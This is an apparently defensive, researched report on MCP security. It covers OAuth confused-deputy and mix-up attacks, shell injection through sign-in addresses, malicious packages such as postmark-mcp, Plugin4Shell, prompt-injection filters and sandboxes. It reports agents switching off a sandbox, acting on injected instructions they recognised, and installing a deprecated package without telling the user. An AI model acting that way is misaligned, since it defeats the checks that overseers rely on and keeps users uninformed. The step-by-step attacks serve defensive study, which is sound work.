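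This procedure developed over three revisions in 2025. The table draws on accounts by the identity companies Descope, WorkOS (2026) and Auth0 (*Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update*, 2026).

| Specification | Main additions |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | OAuth for logins over HTTP, with `/authorize`, `/token` and `/register` as default addresses |
| June 2025 | Protected resource metadata instead of the default addresses; clients name the intended server when they ask for a token; servers check the audience |
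| November 2025 | Client metadata documents as the recommended way for a client to identify itself; requests for further scopes only when needed; consent before a client installs a local server |

WorkOS calls naming the intended server and checking the audience "still widely omitted", but gives no count.

### A proxy that shares one client ID

Some large services don't let unknown clients register themselves. Alpic gives Google and GitHub as examples, and says developers had to put another login provider in front of them. An MCP server can also take this role. It registers once with the service, receives one client ID, and passes requests along for every MCP client that connects to it, so all these clients look like the same application to the service.

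This can make the proxy a confused deputy. Model Context Protocol's best practices describe the attack:

1. The user signs in to the service through the proxy in the normal way. The service asks for consent and leaves a cookie in the browser, recording that the user has approved the proxy's client ID.
2. The attacker registers a client of their own with the proxy and gives an address they control as the redirect URI.
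3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a sign-in for this new client, and the user clicks it.
4. The service sees the familiar client ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent page.
5. The proxy issues an authorization code for the attacker's client and sends the browser, with the code, to the attacker's address.
6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and uses the service, through the proxy, as the user.

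PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker started this sign-in and knows the secret. The user did consent once, but to a different application.

The proxy can prevent this by asking the user for consent itself before forwarding them to the service. Its consent page must name the client, list the scopes and show the redirect URI, and the proxy must remember approvals for each client separately. It also must not set the cookie that ties the browser to the sign-in until the user approves, or an attacker could craft a link that bypasses the page. An attacker can give a client a trustworthy-sounding name, so the redirect URI is probably the most useful thing on the page.

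### Tokens for another server

A developer who builds an MCP server for an existing service, such as a company calendar, may be tempted to skip step 8 and have the server forward the client's calendar token without checking it. The specification forbids this practice, called *token passthrough*.

A server that doesn't check a token's audience will accept one that the user gave to somebody else. If the operator of a malicious server receives a user's token, they can present it to the server that skips this check and act as that user. The calendar's logs may also attribute the MCP server's requests to another program, and limits that depend on the caller's identity may stop working. Someone with a stolen token can use the MCP server as a relay to hide where their requests come from.

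Under the specification, a server must accept only tokens issued for it and must never forward them to other services. If it needs to use another service, such as a calendar, it must sign in there as a client and get a separate token. This is more work for the developer, which may be why forwarding tokens is common enough to need its own rule.

The audience check also depends on the authorization server. The client must always name the intended MCP server, but an older authorization server may ignore the name and issue a token without an audience. The MCP server then has to reject the token or find another way to confirm that the token was meant for it.

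### Mixing up two authorization servers

In classic OAuth, thousands of applications connect to one authorization server. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* (2026) points out that MCP reverses this: one host connects to many servers, each of which may use a different authorization server that the host discovers at runtime. An attacker who runs one of these authorization servers can try a *mix-up attack*, in which the client sends the attacker an authorization code that an honest server issued.

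Suppose the user already has an account at `login.example` and now connects to a new server that belongs to the attacker:

1. The attacker's server names `login.attacker.example` as its authorization server, and the client opens the sign-in address there.
2. Instead of showing a login page, the attacker redirects the browser to `login.example`. The new request contains the client ID, redirect URI and hash copied from the old one, but asks for access to the honest weather server.
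3. The user sees a genuine consent page with the name of the application they are using, and approves.
4. `login.example` sends the code to the client.
5. The client is still in the middle of a sign-in at `login.attacker.example`, so it sends the code there, along with the PKCE secret.
6. The attacker redeems both at `login.example` and receives a token for the user's account.

PKCE fails here because the client sends the secret to the attacker. The reply in step 4 doesn't identify its sender, so the client can't notice the switch.

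The July 2026 revision fixes this by adding the sender's identity. The authorization server puts its issuer in the reply, in a parameter called `iss`. The client has recorded the issuer it expects before opening the browser, and it compares the two values before it sends the code anywhere. Duende Software (2026) notes that the parameter comes from an existing OAuth standard, RFC 9207, written to prevent mix-up attacks. The client's decision fits in a few lines of Python:

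```python
def may_redeem(expected_issuer, iss, server_advertises_iss):
    if iss is not None:
        return iss == expected_issuer
    return not server_advertises_iss
```

In the example, the client expects `https://login.attacker.example` and receives `https://login.example`. The values differ, so it throws the code away.

The attacker might try to get past this comparison by naming `https://login.example` as the issuer in their own metadata file. The client would then expect the honest issuer, and the comparison would succeed. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026) prevents this by requiring, in step 2 of the sign-in, that the issuer in a metadata file be identical to the address from which the client derived the file's location. A file at `login.attacker.example` that names a different issuer therefore fails the check.

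The last line of the code leaves a gap. If the reply contains no `iss`, the client continues unless the authorization server has announced that it always sends one. During a mix-up, the client looks for that announcement in the attacker's metadata, and the attacker will leave it out. The check therefore protects the user only if the honest server sends `iss`, which the specification recommends but doesn't require. The maintainers plan to make it mandatory in a future version. Until then, a client that follows every rule can still leak a code issued by an older authorization server.

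The Model Context Protocol proposal for this check also considered giving each authorization server its own redirect URI, which would have let the client identify where a reply came from. The proposal rejected the idea because client metadata documents are fixed files that can't list a redirect URI for every possible issuer.

### When the sign-in address is a command

Before the user can sign in, the client has to open the address that the server supplied. A desktop or command-line client does this by asking the operating system to start a browser. If the client passes the address through a command shell, the shell may treat part of the address as a command.

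#### mcp-remote

When remote MCP servers appeared, many hosts could still only start local ones. The open-source program mcp-remote bridged the gap: the host launched it like a local server, and it forwarded messages to the remote one. In July 2025, JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) described how a malicious server could use it to run commands on the user's computer:

1. The user adds the remote server's address to the host's settings, and the host starts mcp-remote.
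2. The server answers the first request with error 401, so mcp-remote begins the sign-in and fetches the server's metadata.
3. The metadata contains a specially written sign-in address.
4. To open the address, mcp-remote gives it to a JavaScript package called `open`. On Windows, this package builds a command for PowerShell, a Windows shell, with the address inside it.
5. PowerShell evaluates part of the address as a command and runs it.

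The user doesn't have to sign in or approve anything after step 1, and the model plays no part. On macOS and Linux, where the package doesn't use a shell, the researchers could start programs but had little control over the arguments. If the user connected to a legitimate server over unencrypted HTTP, an attacker on the same local network could also carry out the attack by replacing the server's reply.

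The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6. It affects versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in version 0.1.16. JFrog calls this the first full remote code execution on a client in a "real-world scenario", but its researchers carried out the attack on a widely used program, not against real victims.

Others soon found the same mistake elsewhere. In September 2025, Veria Labs' *From MCP to Shell* demonstrated attacks on Claude Code and Gemini CLI through the sign-in address. Obsidian Security's *From well-known to Well-Pwned* traces the mistake to third-party packages that open a browser, which developers use without knowing how the packages start it.

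#### OpenCode

OpenCode, an AI coding agent made by Anomaly, used an old version of the same `open` package. According to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Flaw Lets Malicious MCP Servers Execute Code During Sign-In* (2026), someone reported the package's behaviour on Windows as a risk in 2023, and the package's developers fixed it in version 11, but OpenCode hadn't updated.

The security company Pillar Security reported the flaw to Anomaly on 29 August 2026. The attack closely resembles the one on mcp-remote and works on Windows and in the Linux environment inside Windows. The developer has to start the sign-in, for example with `opencode mcp auth`, so having the server in the settings isn't enough. The server may be harmless when the developer adds it and become malicious later, if an attacker takes it over or acquires its domain.

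The flaw affects versions 1.0.137 to 1.18.32. Anomaly fixed it on 28 September in version 1.18.33 and described the change as a refactoring of the code that opens the browser. It did not publish an advisory or request a CVE. Anomaly told Pillar that malicious MCP servers are outside its threat model, and its security policy describes the servers a user configures as "outside our trust boundary".

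Pillar disclosed the flaw on 19 October. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that Pillar's response is mainly about the lack of a CVE. Companies find vulnerable software with scanners that look up CVEs, so without one they may never learn that they need to update. Pillar also warns other developers against relying on the usual fix of accepting only web addresses, because a valid HTTPS address can contain a malicious command. The important protection is to keep the address away from the shell.

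Pillar is right about the CVE. Like Microsoft's reply about poisoned tool descriptions, Anomaly's position is easier to defend for a local server than for a remote one. A developer who signs in to a remote server hasn't agreed to let it run programs on their machine. Security engineers also usually check data from outside a trust boundary, whereas Anomaly treats the boundary as a reason not to count the flaw. MCP's maintainers do consider checking the client's job, and their best practices forbid clients to open sign-in addresses with shell commands.

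Pillar's proposed severity score of 9.8 is probably too high. Version 3.1 of the scoring system, which JFrog used, allows at most 9.6 for a flaw that requires user action, and here the developer has to start the sign-in.

### Credentials, client identities and sessions since July 2026

Besides the issuer check, the 2026-07-28 revision changed how clients identify themselves. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) states that a client must store its credentials by issuer and never use one issuer's credentials with another. Tigera writes that a client previously might present an ID from one authorization server to a different one, and that this sometimes worked. The rule matters most when the credentials include a secret, because a malicious operator could otherwise change a server's metadata to point to an authorization server they control and collect the secrets clients send there.

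The revision also deprecates *dynamic client registration*, in which an authorization server automatically issues a new ID to any client that requests one. The server has to create and store a record for anyone on the internet who makes a request. Parecki (2025) describes careless clients that register again every time a user logs in, and calls the security implications a massive barrier to adoption by large companies.

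Instead, the client's developer publishes a *client ID metadata document*, and the document's web address serves as the client ID. Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) requires at least these three fields:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://host.example/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Demo Host",
  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
}
```

The authorization server fetches the file, checks that `client_id` matches the file's address, and accepts only the listed redirect URIs. An attacker can copy the client ID, but can't have authorization codes sent to their own website, because they can't edit the file on `host.example`.

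This protection is weaker for desktop applications. The redirect URI in the example points to the user's own computer, where any other program can pose as Demo Host and wait for the code. The specification describes this risk but only recommends that authorization servers show an extra warning. Authorization servers also have to fetch an address that a stranger supplied, so they need protection against server-side request forgery.

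Metadata documents don't prevent the earlier design attacks either. An attacker can publish a document for their own client as easily as register it, so a proxy with a shared client ID still needs its own consent page. Metadata documents may also make mix-up attacks easier. A dynamically registered client has a different ID at each authorization server, but a published ID is the same everywhere, so the attacker receives the right ID in the first request. This makes it more important for authorization servers to send `iss`.

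The change will take time. The document format was still a draft in July 2026, when Parecki and Smith published the latest version of *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (2026). Zuplo notes that dynamic registration can't be removed from the specification before the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027.

The maintainers removed sessions mainly so that large services could spread requests over many machines. Previously, a server gave the client a session ID at the start, and the client sent it in a header with every later request. The revision removed this ID, so an attacker can no longer steal it, but servers still have to keep track of things such as the contents of a shopping basket.

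### Do the new rules answer the new risks?

Akamai published a list of risks in June 2026, after the maintainers had released a near-final version of the specification. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) summarises the list. The article also claims that the revision "mandates OAuth 2.1", but a login is optional, and the requirement applies only to servers that have one.

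Several of the risks come from leaving the server's state with the client. A server can create a *handle*, such as a basket number, that the model passes back as an argument in later calls. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that a prompt injection could read or plant a handle, and that whoever holds the handle has a valid credential.

That would be true of a badly built server. The Model Context Protocol's best practices forbid servers to treat a handle as proof of identity, and recommend storing it with the user ID from the token. If someone else then presents the handle, the user IDs don't match and the server rejects the request. But this check is only recommended, and it can't work on a server without a login, which has no user ID to compare. Kale is right that the handle is now in the conversation, where an attacker's text can reach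 it, whereas the old session ID was in a header that wasn't passed to the model.

While a server waits for the user's answer, it can also give the client the state of its unfinished task. In an example from the announcement of the near-final version (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a server asks whether to delete three files and gives the client encoded text to return with the answer. Anyone can decode this text, which contains a step number and the list of files, so a dishonest client could change the list after the user has agreed. Akamai recommends cryptographic verification, such as a signature that the server checks when the text comes back.

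The July 2026 revision requires each HTTP request to give the method and the tool's name in its headers, so that a gateway in front of the server can block certain tools without reading the whole message. An attacker could write `get_forecast` in the header and call `delete_account` in the body. The gateway would let the request through, and the server would delete the account. Servers must therefore compare the headers with the body and reject the request if they differ, and the revision defines a `HeaderMismatch` error for this. The headers aren't a reliable way to block tools if the server behind the gateway runs an older version, because that server may ignore them.

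Other risks on Akamai's list depend on how developers use new features. A server can have the client copy a tool's argument into a header. If that argument is a password, it may end up in logs, since many systems log headers. An attacker can add invented fields to `_meta`, for example to claim administrator rights, but this works only if the server relies on them. Attackers can also start resource-intensive, long-running tasks and abandon them, which operators can counter with per-user limits.

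### A valid token and an unwanted call

Even when sign-in works correctly, it proves only that the user once gave this client certain permissions. If a stranger's email leads the model to forward a private document, the call still carries a genuine token with the correct issuer, server and scope, so checking the token won't stop it.

Tigera, which sells software for controlling AI agents, describes several things the token leaves out. It identifies the host, but not which of the host's agents made the call. If one agent delegates work to another, the last server can identify only its immediate caller. A scope covers a kind of action rather than a particular one. A company might want its finance agent to read a ledger but never transfer more than a certain amount, and a typical scope can't encode that limit.

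Narrow scopes still limit the damage. If the host has permission only to read mail, the server will refuse to send the document, whatever the model has read. The specification supports this by letting a client start with few permissions and ask for more when a server refuses a call. The user can then refuse the extra permission, but the decision covers sending mail in general rather than a particular message.

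## Packages and registries: who supplies the server

A login keeps strangers away from a server, but it doesn't protect users from the server's developer. In September 2025, the developer of an email server called postmark-mcp released an update that sent a copy of every outgoing message to the developer's own address. Koi, the security company that discovered this, considers postmark-mcp the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

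### From a package to a running program

Most local servers reach users as *packages*, bundles of code that an author uploads to a public *package registry*. JavaScript packages usually go to npm and Python packages to PyPI. Separate MCP registries, such as Smithery and the official one, help people find servers, but their listings often point to a package stored elsewhere.

Users rarely download a package by hand. Launchers such as `npx` for JavaScript and `uvx` for Python fetch a package and run it in one step, so the host's settings only have to name it:

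```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "weather": {
      "command": "uvx",
      "args": ["weather-mcp@1.4.2"]
    }
  }
}
```

This entry *pins* the server to version 1.4.2. Without the version number, the launcher would use the newest version, unless it still had a copy of the server from an earlier run.

The weather package also needs other packages, for example to send web requests. These *dependencies* have dependencies of their own, and the launcher fetches them all. Any of them can run code with the user's permissions, so a user who installs one server may be trusting dozens of authors.

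### postmark-mcp: one added line

Companies use Postmark to send automated email such as invoices and password resets. Its MCP server was available on GitHub, but Postmark had never published it on npm, so the name postmark-mcp was free there. A developer with the username phanpak copied the code and uploaded it to npm under that name.

According to Koi, the first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put the author's address in the BCC field of each message, hiding it from the other recipients.

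An approval prompt couldn't have revealed the extra recipient. The model wrote an ordinary call, which was all the host could show the user, and the server added the recipient afterwards. Pinning the tool description wouldn't have helped either, because only the server's code had changed.

The whole affair took less than two weeks:

- On 15 September 2025, the developer uploaded the package, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025).
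- On 17 September, the malicious version followed, as The Hacker News (2025) reports.
- Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September.
- On 26 September, a public database listed the package as malicious from version 1.0.16 on, in OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025).

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi asked for an explanation. This stopped new installations, but existing copies could keep forwarding mail.

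Koi estimated the damage from 1,500 downloads a week. It assumed that 20% of these were in active use, which gives 300 organisations, and that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi calls this a guess. The weakest step is treating each active download as a separate organisation, since one company can download a package many times. Koi names no organisation that lost mail.

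The email company Paubox reports that the package was downloaded 1,643 times before it disappeared. That total is consistent with Koi's weekly figure only if the package was about as new as ThaiCERT says. But Koi describes a tool that teams had relied on for months. If ThaiCERT's date is right, the developer released all the harmless versions within two days, and users had little time to come to trust the package.

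### What a registry listing vouches for

A listing on npm shows only that somebody with an account published a package under a name that nobody else had taken, so a package with a company's name in it may come from a publisher with no connection to that company.

npm does offer *scoped* names, which begin with an owner's name and which only that owner can use. But a user can easily overlook the missing prefix on an imitation. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* describes `mcp-server-postgres`, which imitated the official scoped server for the Postgres database. On installation, before any host had connected to it as a server, it sent the computer's name and a few other details to an outside address. That address contained the word "canary", so this may have been somebody's experiment.

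To test how easily a stranger could get a package into registries that specialise in MCP, OX Security submitted a trial package to 11 of them as part of its research on launch commands. Nine accepted it. OX Security calls the package a "malicious trial balloon" but doesn't explain in its overview what the package did or name the registries. The test was evidently harmless.

The result shows that most of these registries would list an unknown publisher's server. Because the package was harmless, the test doesn't show whether they would have missed real malware. It also doesn't show how many people would have installed the server. OX Security's claim to have "poisoned" nine registries is therefore too strong. Its advice to use official directories is sensible, but users can't learn from the test which directories are safer, because the overview doesn't identify the two registries that kept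 the package out.

Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors, has also had problems with publisher identity. The Eclipse Foundation, which operates the registry, confirmed in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that developers had accidentally exposed some of their publishing tokens. Anyone who found such a token could have published or changed extensions under the developer's name. In the summer of 2026, researchers found 150 imitations of trusted extensions there. TechRepublic's *77 Counterfeit Open VSX Extensions Collected Developer and CI/CD Data* (2026) reports that 77 of them appeared within a week and sent data to the same newly registered domain.

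### Abandoned servers that models remember

A developer who asks a coding agent to "set up a GitHub MCP" leaves the choice of package to the model. The security company Glow examined transcripts of real coding sessions and found agents installing servers that their maintainers had abandoned, a problem it named MCPhantom.

Many of the unmaintained MCP servers that AI coding agents install were Anthropic's early reference servers, which the maintainers archived in May 2025. GitHub maintains its own server, but in one documented session the agent chose the archived one. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that in 98% of the sessions where an agent chose an old package, it apparently took the package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package.

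Glow included only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so the 98% is about where the bad choices came from and can't be used to estimate how often agents make them. The pattern appeared in several products and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, so one company's training data can't be the whole explanation.

Glow found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst is in a server that lets an agent control a web browser. Injected text can lead the agent to tell the server to start a different program instead of the browser, and the host allows this because the user has already approved browsing. Glow has seen no attacks that use the flaw. The maintainers closed Glow's report as out of scope because the server is archived.

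People and build systems still download the deprecated packages, with more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025. npm can mark a package as deprecated, but `npx` installs it anyway. In one session, the agent looked up the package, received the reply "This package is deprecated", installed it and didn't tell the user.

The owners can't easily withdraw the packages either. npm doesn't let an owner remove an established package if it had 300 or more downloads in the previous week, if it has several owners, or if other public packages depend on it. The old GitHub server had 185,239 downloads in one week and has six owners.

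Pinning a version makes no difference here, because the same thing will happen to every version. Hosts could refuse deprecated packages or at least warn the user. Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, objects that this works only if every host does it. That seems too pessimistic, because each host that added the check would protect its own users.

### One pinned server, fifteen sets of dependencies

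James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that a server can change from week to week even when its version is pinned. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* describes his example, a server on an administrator's workstation in Corelight's lab. Over five weeks, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed its settings. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including a cryptography library and the MCP SDK.

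Authors usually declare dependencies as ranges, such as version 2.0 or later of a library. Each time the launcher builds the server's environment, it looks for versions that fit, so the result depends on which versions are newest that day. A *lock file* avoids this by listing the exact version of every dependency, preferably with a hash of its contents. One server in the lab came with a lock file, but `uvx` ignored it and used the declared ranges.

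The pin therefore kept the server's own code the same but let its dependencies change. Lagermann reports no malicious code among the changes. But an attacker who takes over one of these packages, even for an hour, can reach any machine that rebuilds its environment in that time. One server in the lab started 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a stored environment, but the launcher built a new one about every two days. The servers on this workstation could reach 11 management systems, including the firewall.

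Corelight then reviewed 35 servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended setup fetched dependencies from a public registry. Some did so at every launch and others only at installation, which is less risky because a user installs a server far less often than a host starts it.

### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

A *plugin* is an add-on for a coding agent that can bundle skills, hooks and MCP servers. Marketplaces can pin a plugin to a *commit*, a saved state of its repository. Git identifies each commit by a hash of its contents. Pinning to a commit should be more secure than pinning to a version number, because an attacker can't change the files without changing the hash.

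In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all failed to enforce such pins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* explains that the agents requested the pinned commit but never verified that they had received it. ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* adds how an attacker could exploit this in the first three:

1. The marketplace reviews a harmless commit and records its hash.
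2. The attacker, who controls the plugin's repository, creates a *branch*, a named line of development. The branch contains malicious code, and its name is the recorded hash.
3. The agent asks Git for the hash. If the attacker has made this branch the repository's default, Git may treat the hash as the branch's name and deliver the malicious files.
4. The agent runs the plugin as if it were the reviewed one.

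A different ambiguity in Git made Gemini CLI vulnerable. In all four cases, the agent could have detected the swap by comparing the commit Git actually checked out with the pinned commit.

AIR built working demonstrations for all four agents and calls the attack zero-click. The label fits better here than in most cases because Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the malicious code can arrive without any action by the user. But the user must have installed the plugin earlier, and existing installations receive the malicious code only when the marketplace moves its pin to a new commit.

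The attacker also needs to control the repository, either as the plugin's original author or by taking over someone else's repository. In earlier research, AIR counted 925 hijacked skills with 134,000 affected agents, but its summary doesn't make clear whether attackers or AIR's own researchers had taken over the skills.

Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) lists fixes in Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0. Google had deprecated Gemini CLI and planned no fix. Microsoft hadn't fixed Copilot when AIR published. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, replied that its site forbids branch names that look like hashes. That protects plugins hosted on GitHub, but Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites, some of which, such as Bitbucket, allow these names.

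AIR concludes that only a fix in the agent fully solves the problem. AIR has an interest in the subject because it sells a marketplace, but its argument is sound. Even a marketplace that chooses the right hash can't control what the agent does with it.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, an attacker used Cursor's extension marketplace to offer users a modified copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the copy was available from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. An extension isn't an MCP server, but it reaches developers in much the same way and runs with the editor's permissions.

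The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It added the attacker's key to the SSH keys authorized to log in to the computer, opened a tunnel to the attacker's server, and set itself to restart after a reboot. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) adds that the code sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials. The names would have helped the attacker choose which machines to return to.

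Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, described the backdoor for the security company Phorion the next day. The title is misleading, because nobody had broken into Anthropic's systems or changed its own release. Cursor published the cause on 13 November, the date given in Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* summarises the steps:

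1. The attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for others, and that Fireworks had exposed.
2. The key opened a read-only store of past coding sessions, a few of which contained credentials.
3. With those credentials, the attacker reached some of Cursor's internal services and found more.
4. The attacker used a stolen internal credential to put the modified extension directly into the marketplace's *cache*, the store of ready-made copies that it sends to users.

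The attacker therefore didn't need Anthropic's publishing account or a convincing imitation of its name. Users who asked for the genuine extension by its own identifier got the modified one.

Cursor says that at most 5,000 users received the affected versions, according to an update quoted in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026). The company based this figure on requests for those versions that day, so it is an upper limit on installations. Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313. The company later added 2.1.312, so users of that version who relied on the first notice would have wrongly thought they were safe.

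The backdoor often failed because the attacker could log in only if the computer's SSH service was running, and Cursor says the extension usually lacked the administrator rights to turn it on. Hall cautions that some developers already have the service on, and on their Macs the backdoor was ready to use. Uninstalling the extension didn't remove the SSH key or the startup scripts, so every affected user had to remove them separately.

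### Updating too soon or too late

A pin helps only if it covers the part that an attacker can change, and if something checks it.

| Case | What the user could rely on | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp without a version number | The package's name | The author could release malicious code as an update |
| Corelight's server | The version of the server | Its dependencies changed |
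| Plugin4Shell | The recorded hash of a reviewed commit | The agent could receive other files and not notice |
| Claude Code extension | The publisher's identifier | The marketplace delivered modified files |
| Abandoned reference servers | The same code every time | Known flaws stay in it |

Corelight tested the strictest remedy on five servers. It pinned each to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, and started it directly instead of through a launcher. Help Net Security reports that the servers started 457 times over the next two weeks, and their lists of installed packages never changed.

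A lock file keeps a package at the version installed when the file was created, whether or not that version is safe. It would have protected someone who had locked an earlier version of postmark-mcp, but a new user who installed version 1.0.16 would have locked in the malicious code.

Freezing a server's packages also keeps out fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were older than the versions the launcher would have installed that day, and some of them mattered for security. Lagermann has his own servers checked for known vulnerabilities every night and updates any affected server the next morning. A company can automate this, but few individual developers will do it for every server they use.

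Waiting a little before each update is a compromise that takes less work. The consultancy Thoughtworks recommends a short review window for new releases, with a faster route for urgent security fixes. A one-day wait would probably have spared most of Cursor's affected users, since the marketplace offered the modified extension for only 11 hours. It wouldn't have been enough for postmark-mcp, whose malicious version was out for eight days before Koi's report. Security companies scan new releases automatically, which is how Koi noticed postmark-mcp, so discovery doesn't depend only on less careful users who update immediately. The faster route needs its own check, since an attacker can label a malicious release as an urgent fix.

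Cursor would have rejected the modified copy of the extension if it had required Anthropic's signature and checked it before installation, because the attacker had no access to Anthropic's systems. A signature from the marketplace would have given weaker protection, since the attacker was already inside Cursor's systems. For postmark-mcp, a signature would have proved only that phanpak had published the package. A *provenance* record, which links a package to the repository and the build that produced it, would have been more useful, because it could have shown anyone who checked it that the package didn't come from Postmark's repository.

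A curated registry can do that work for its users. Curators could have rejected postmark-mcp because Postmark hadn't published it, and they can remove abandoned servers. Glow suggests that companies approve one server per service, preferably the one from the service's owner. Users then have fewer servers to choose from, and they wait longer for updates because curators have to review each one. If curators reviewed only the first version, they would approve a server like postmark-mcp while it was still harmless.

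## Defences that do not rely on the model's judgement

Pinning a package or signing a tool definition protects users from tampering, but a non-malicious server can still deliver text written by a third party. Most hosts rely on either the user or a second model to detect attacks in that text. The user reviews actions at an approval prompt, while the second model screens what the agent reads and does. Both miss some attacks. Other defences restrict the agent in advance, so they can work even if an attack goes undetected.

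### Approval fatigue in numbers

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object when a dialog gives them something to consider.

The study of 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Only 13.6% of them refused a dangerous command, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. But that can't easily explain the decline, because the projects weren't theirs at the start of the session either.

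Many users have turned off some of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets Claude run certain shell commands without asking. Many of these rules cover an interpreter such as Python, and the Google Docs attack on Cursor needed the same setting. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks.

### Filters that look for attacks

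Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. Its *classifier*, a model that sorts inputs into categories, checks each tool call and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Another filter scans web pages, files and tool results for injected instructions, and adds a warning to Claude's context if it finds any. The warning helps only if Claude acts on it, and in the framework study of tool poisoning, Sonnet 5 sometimes recognised an injection and sent the data anyway.

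Auto mode also suspends rules broad enough to allow any code, so a command that starts a Python script has to pass the classifier.

In the tester study, the classifier alone would have blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised that only to 943. The safety company Apollo Research also tested the classifier with synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses. It missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

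The Trajectory Labs tests, in which no prompt injection got past auto mode, are less informative. Only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models without permission checks, so the filters had few to stop. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show more clearly what a filter can add. When the model ran in Codex without restrictions, 19.03% of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% with Codex's automatic reviewer. Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison, notes that OpenAI has since updated the reviewer.

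### Why 1% is too high

An agent that reads email or web pages may encounter many attacks. If each has a probability *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The term $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that every attempt fails. With *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, it is about 37%, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63%.

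| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.83% (GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review) | 45% | 99.8% | Over 99.99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.09% (recent Claude models without permission checks) | 0.9% | 9% | 59% |

Even if 720 independent attack attempts all fail in a test, the true success rate could still be about 0.4% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). At that rate, an attacker would have a 34% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

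Real attacks are rarely independent. If a hostile email fails against an agent, the same email will probably fail the next time too, so the table overstates the risk from one message sent repeatedly. It is more accurate for varied messages sent to many users. Attackers who adapt to a defence also succeed more often than the fixed attacks used in tests.

Willison (2025) argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that "in application security 99% is a failing grade." Developers wouldn't accept a protection against SQL injection that failed once in a hundred attempts. Filters are still useful, since a user with auto mode is probably safer than one who approves everything. But a host shouldn't depend on a filter alone if a single successful attack could expose a company's files.

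### What a sandbox stops

A sandbox restricts programs through the operating system, whatever the model decides. The script in the Google Docs attack would have run into several kinds of limit:

- With a limit on network access, the agent couldn't have downloaded the script, and the script couldn't have opened a connection to the attacker.
- With a limit on writing files, the script couldn't have changed the terminal's startup files to survive a restart. To protect the SSH keys, the sandbox would have had to restrict *reading* as well.
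- With a limit on processes, the script couldn't have inspected or controlled the user's other programs. The limits also have to apply to every program the script starts, or it could escape by starting another one.

Codex has such a sandbox on by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, describes a default mode called `workspace-write` that keeps network access off unless the user enables it. Claude Code's sandbox is optional, and Anthropic made the classifier the default in August. Cursor has a sandbox too, but in Forever Security's test the agent was able to switch it off.

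Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability. For example, a build that downloads packages needs network access to at least one registry. If the sandbox gets in the way too often, a developer may turn it off.

A sandbox also can't prevent harm through tools that the agent has permission to use. Codex's network rules apply to commands and the programs they start. A call to a remote MCP server for email goes through the MCP client, so the server can send a stolen document even if commands have no internet access. Local servers need their own restrictions, because the host may start them outside the sandbox it uses for commands.

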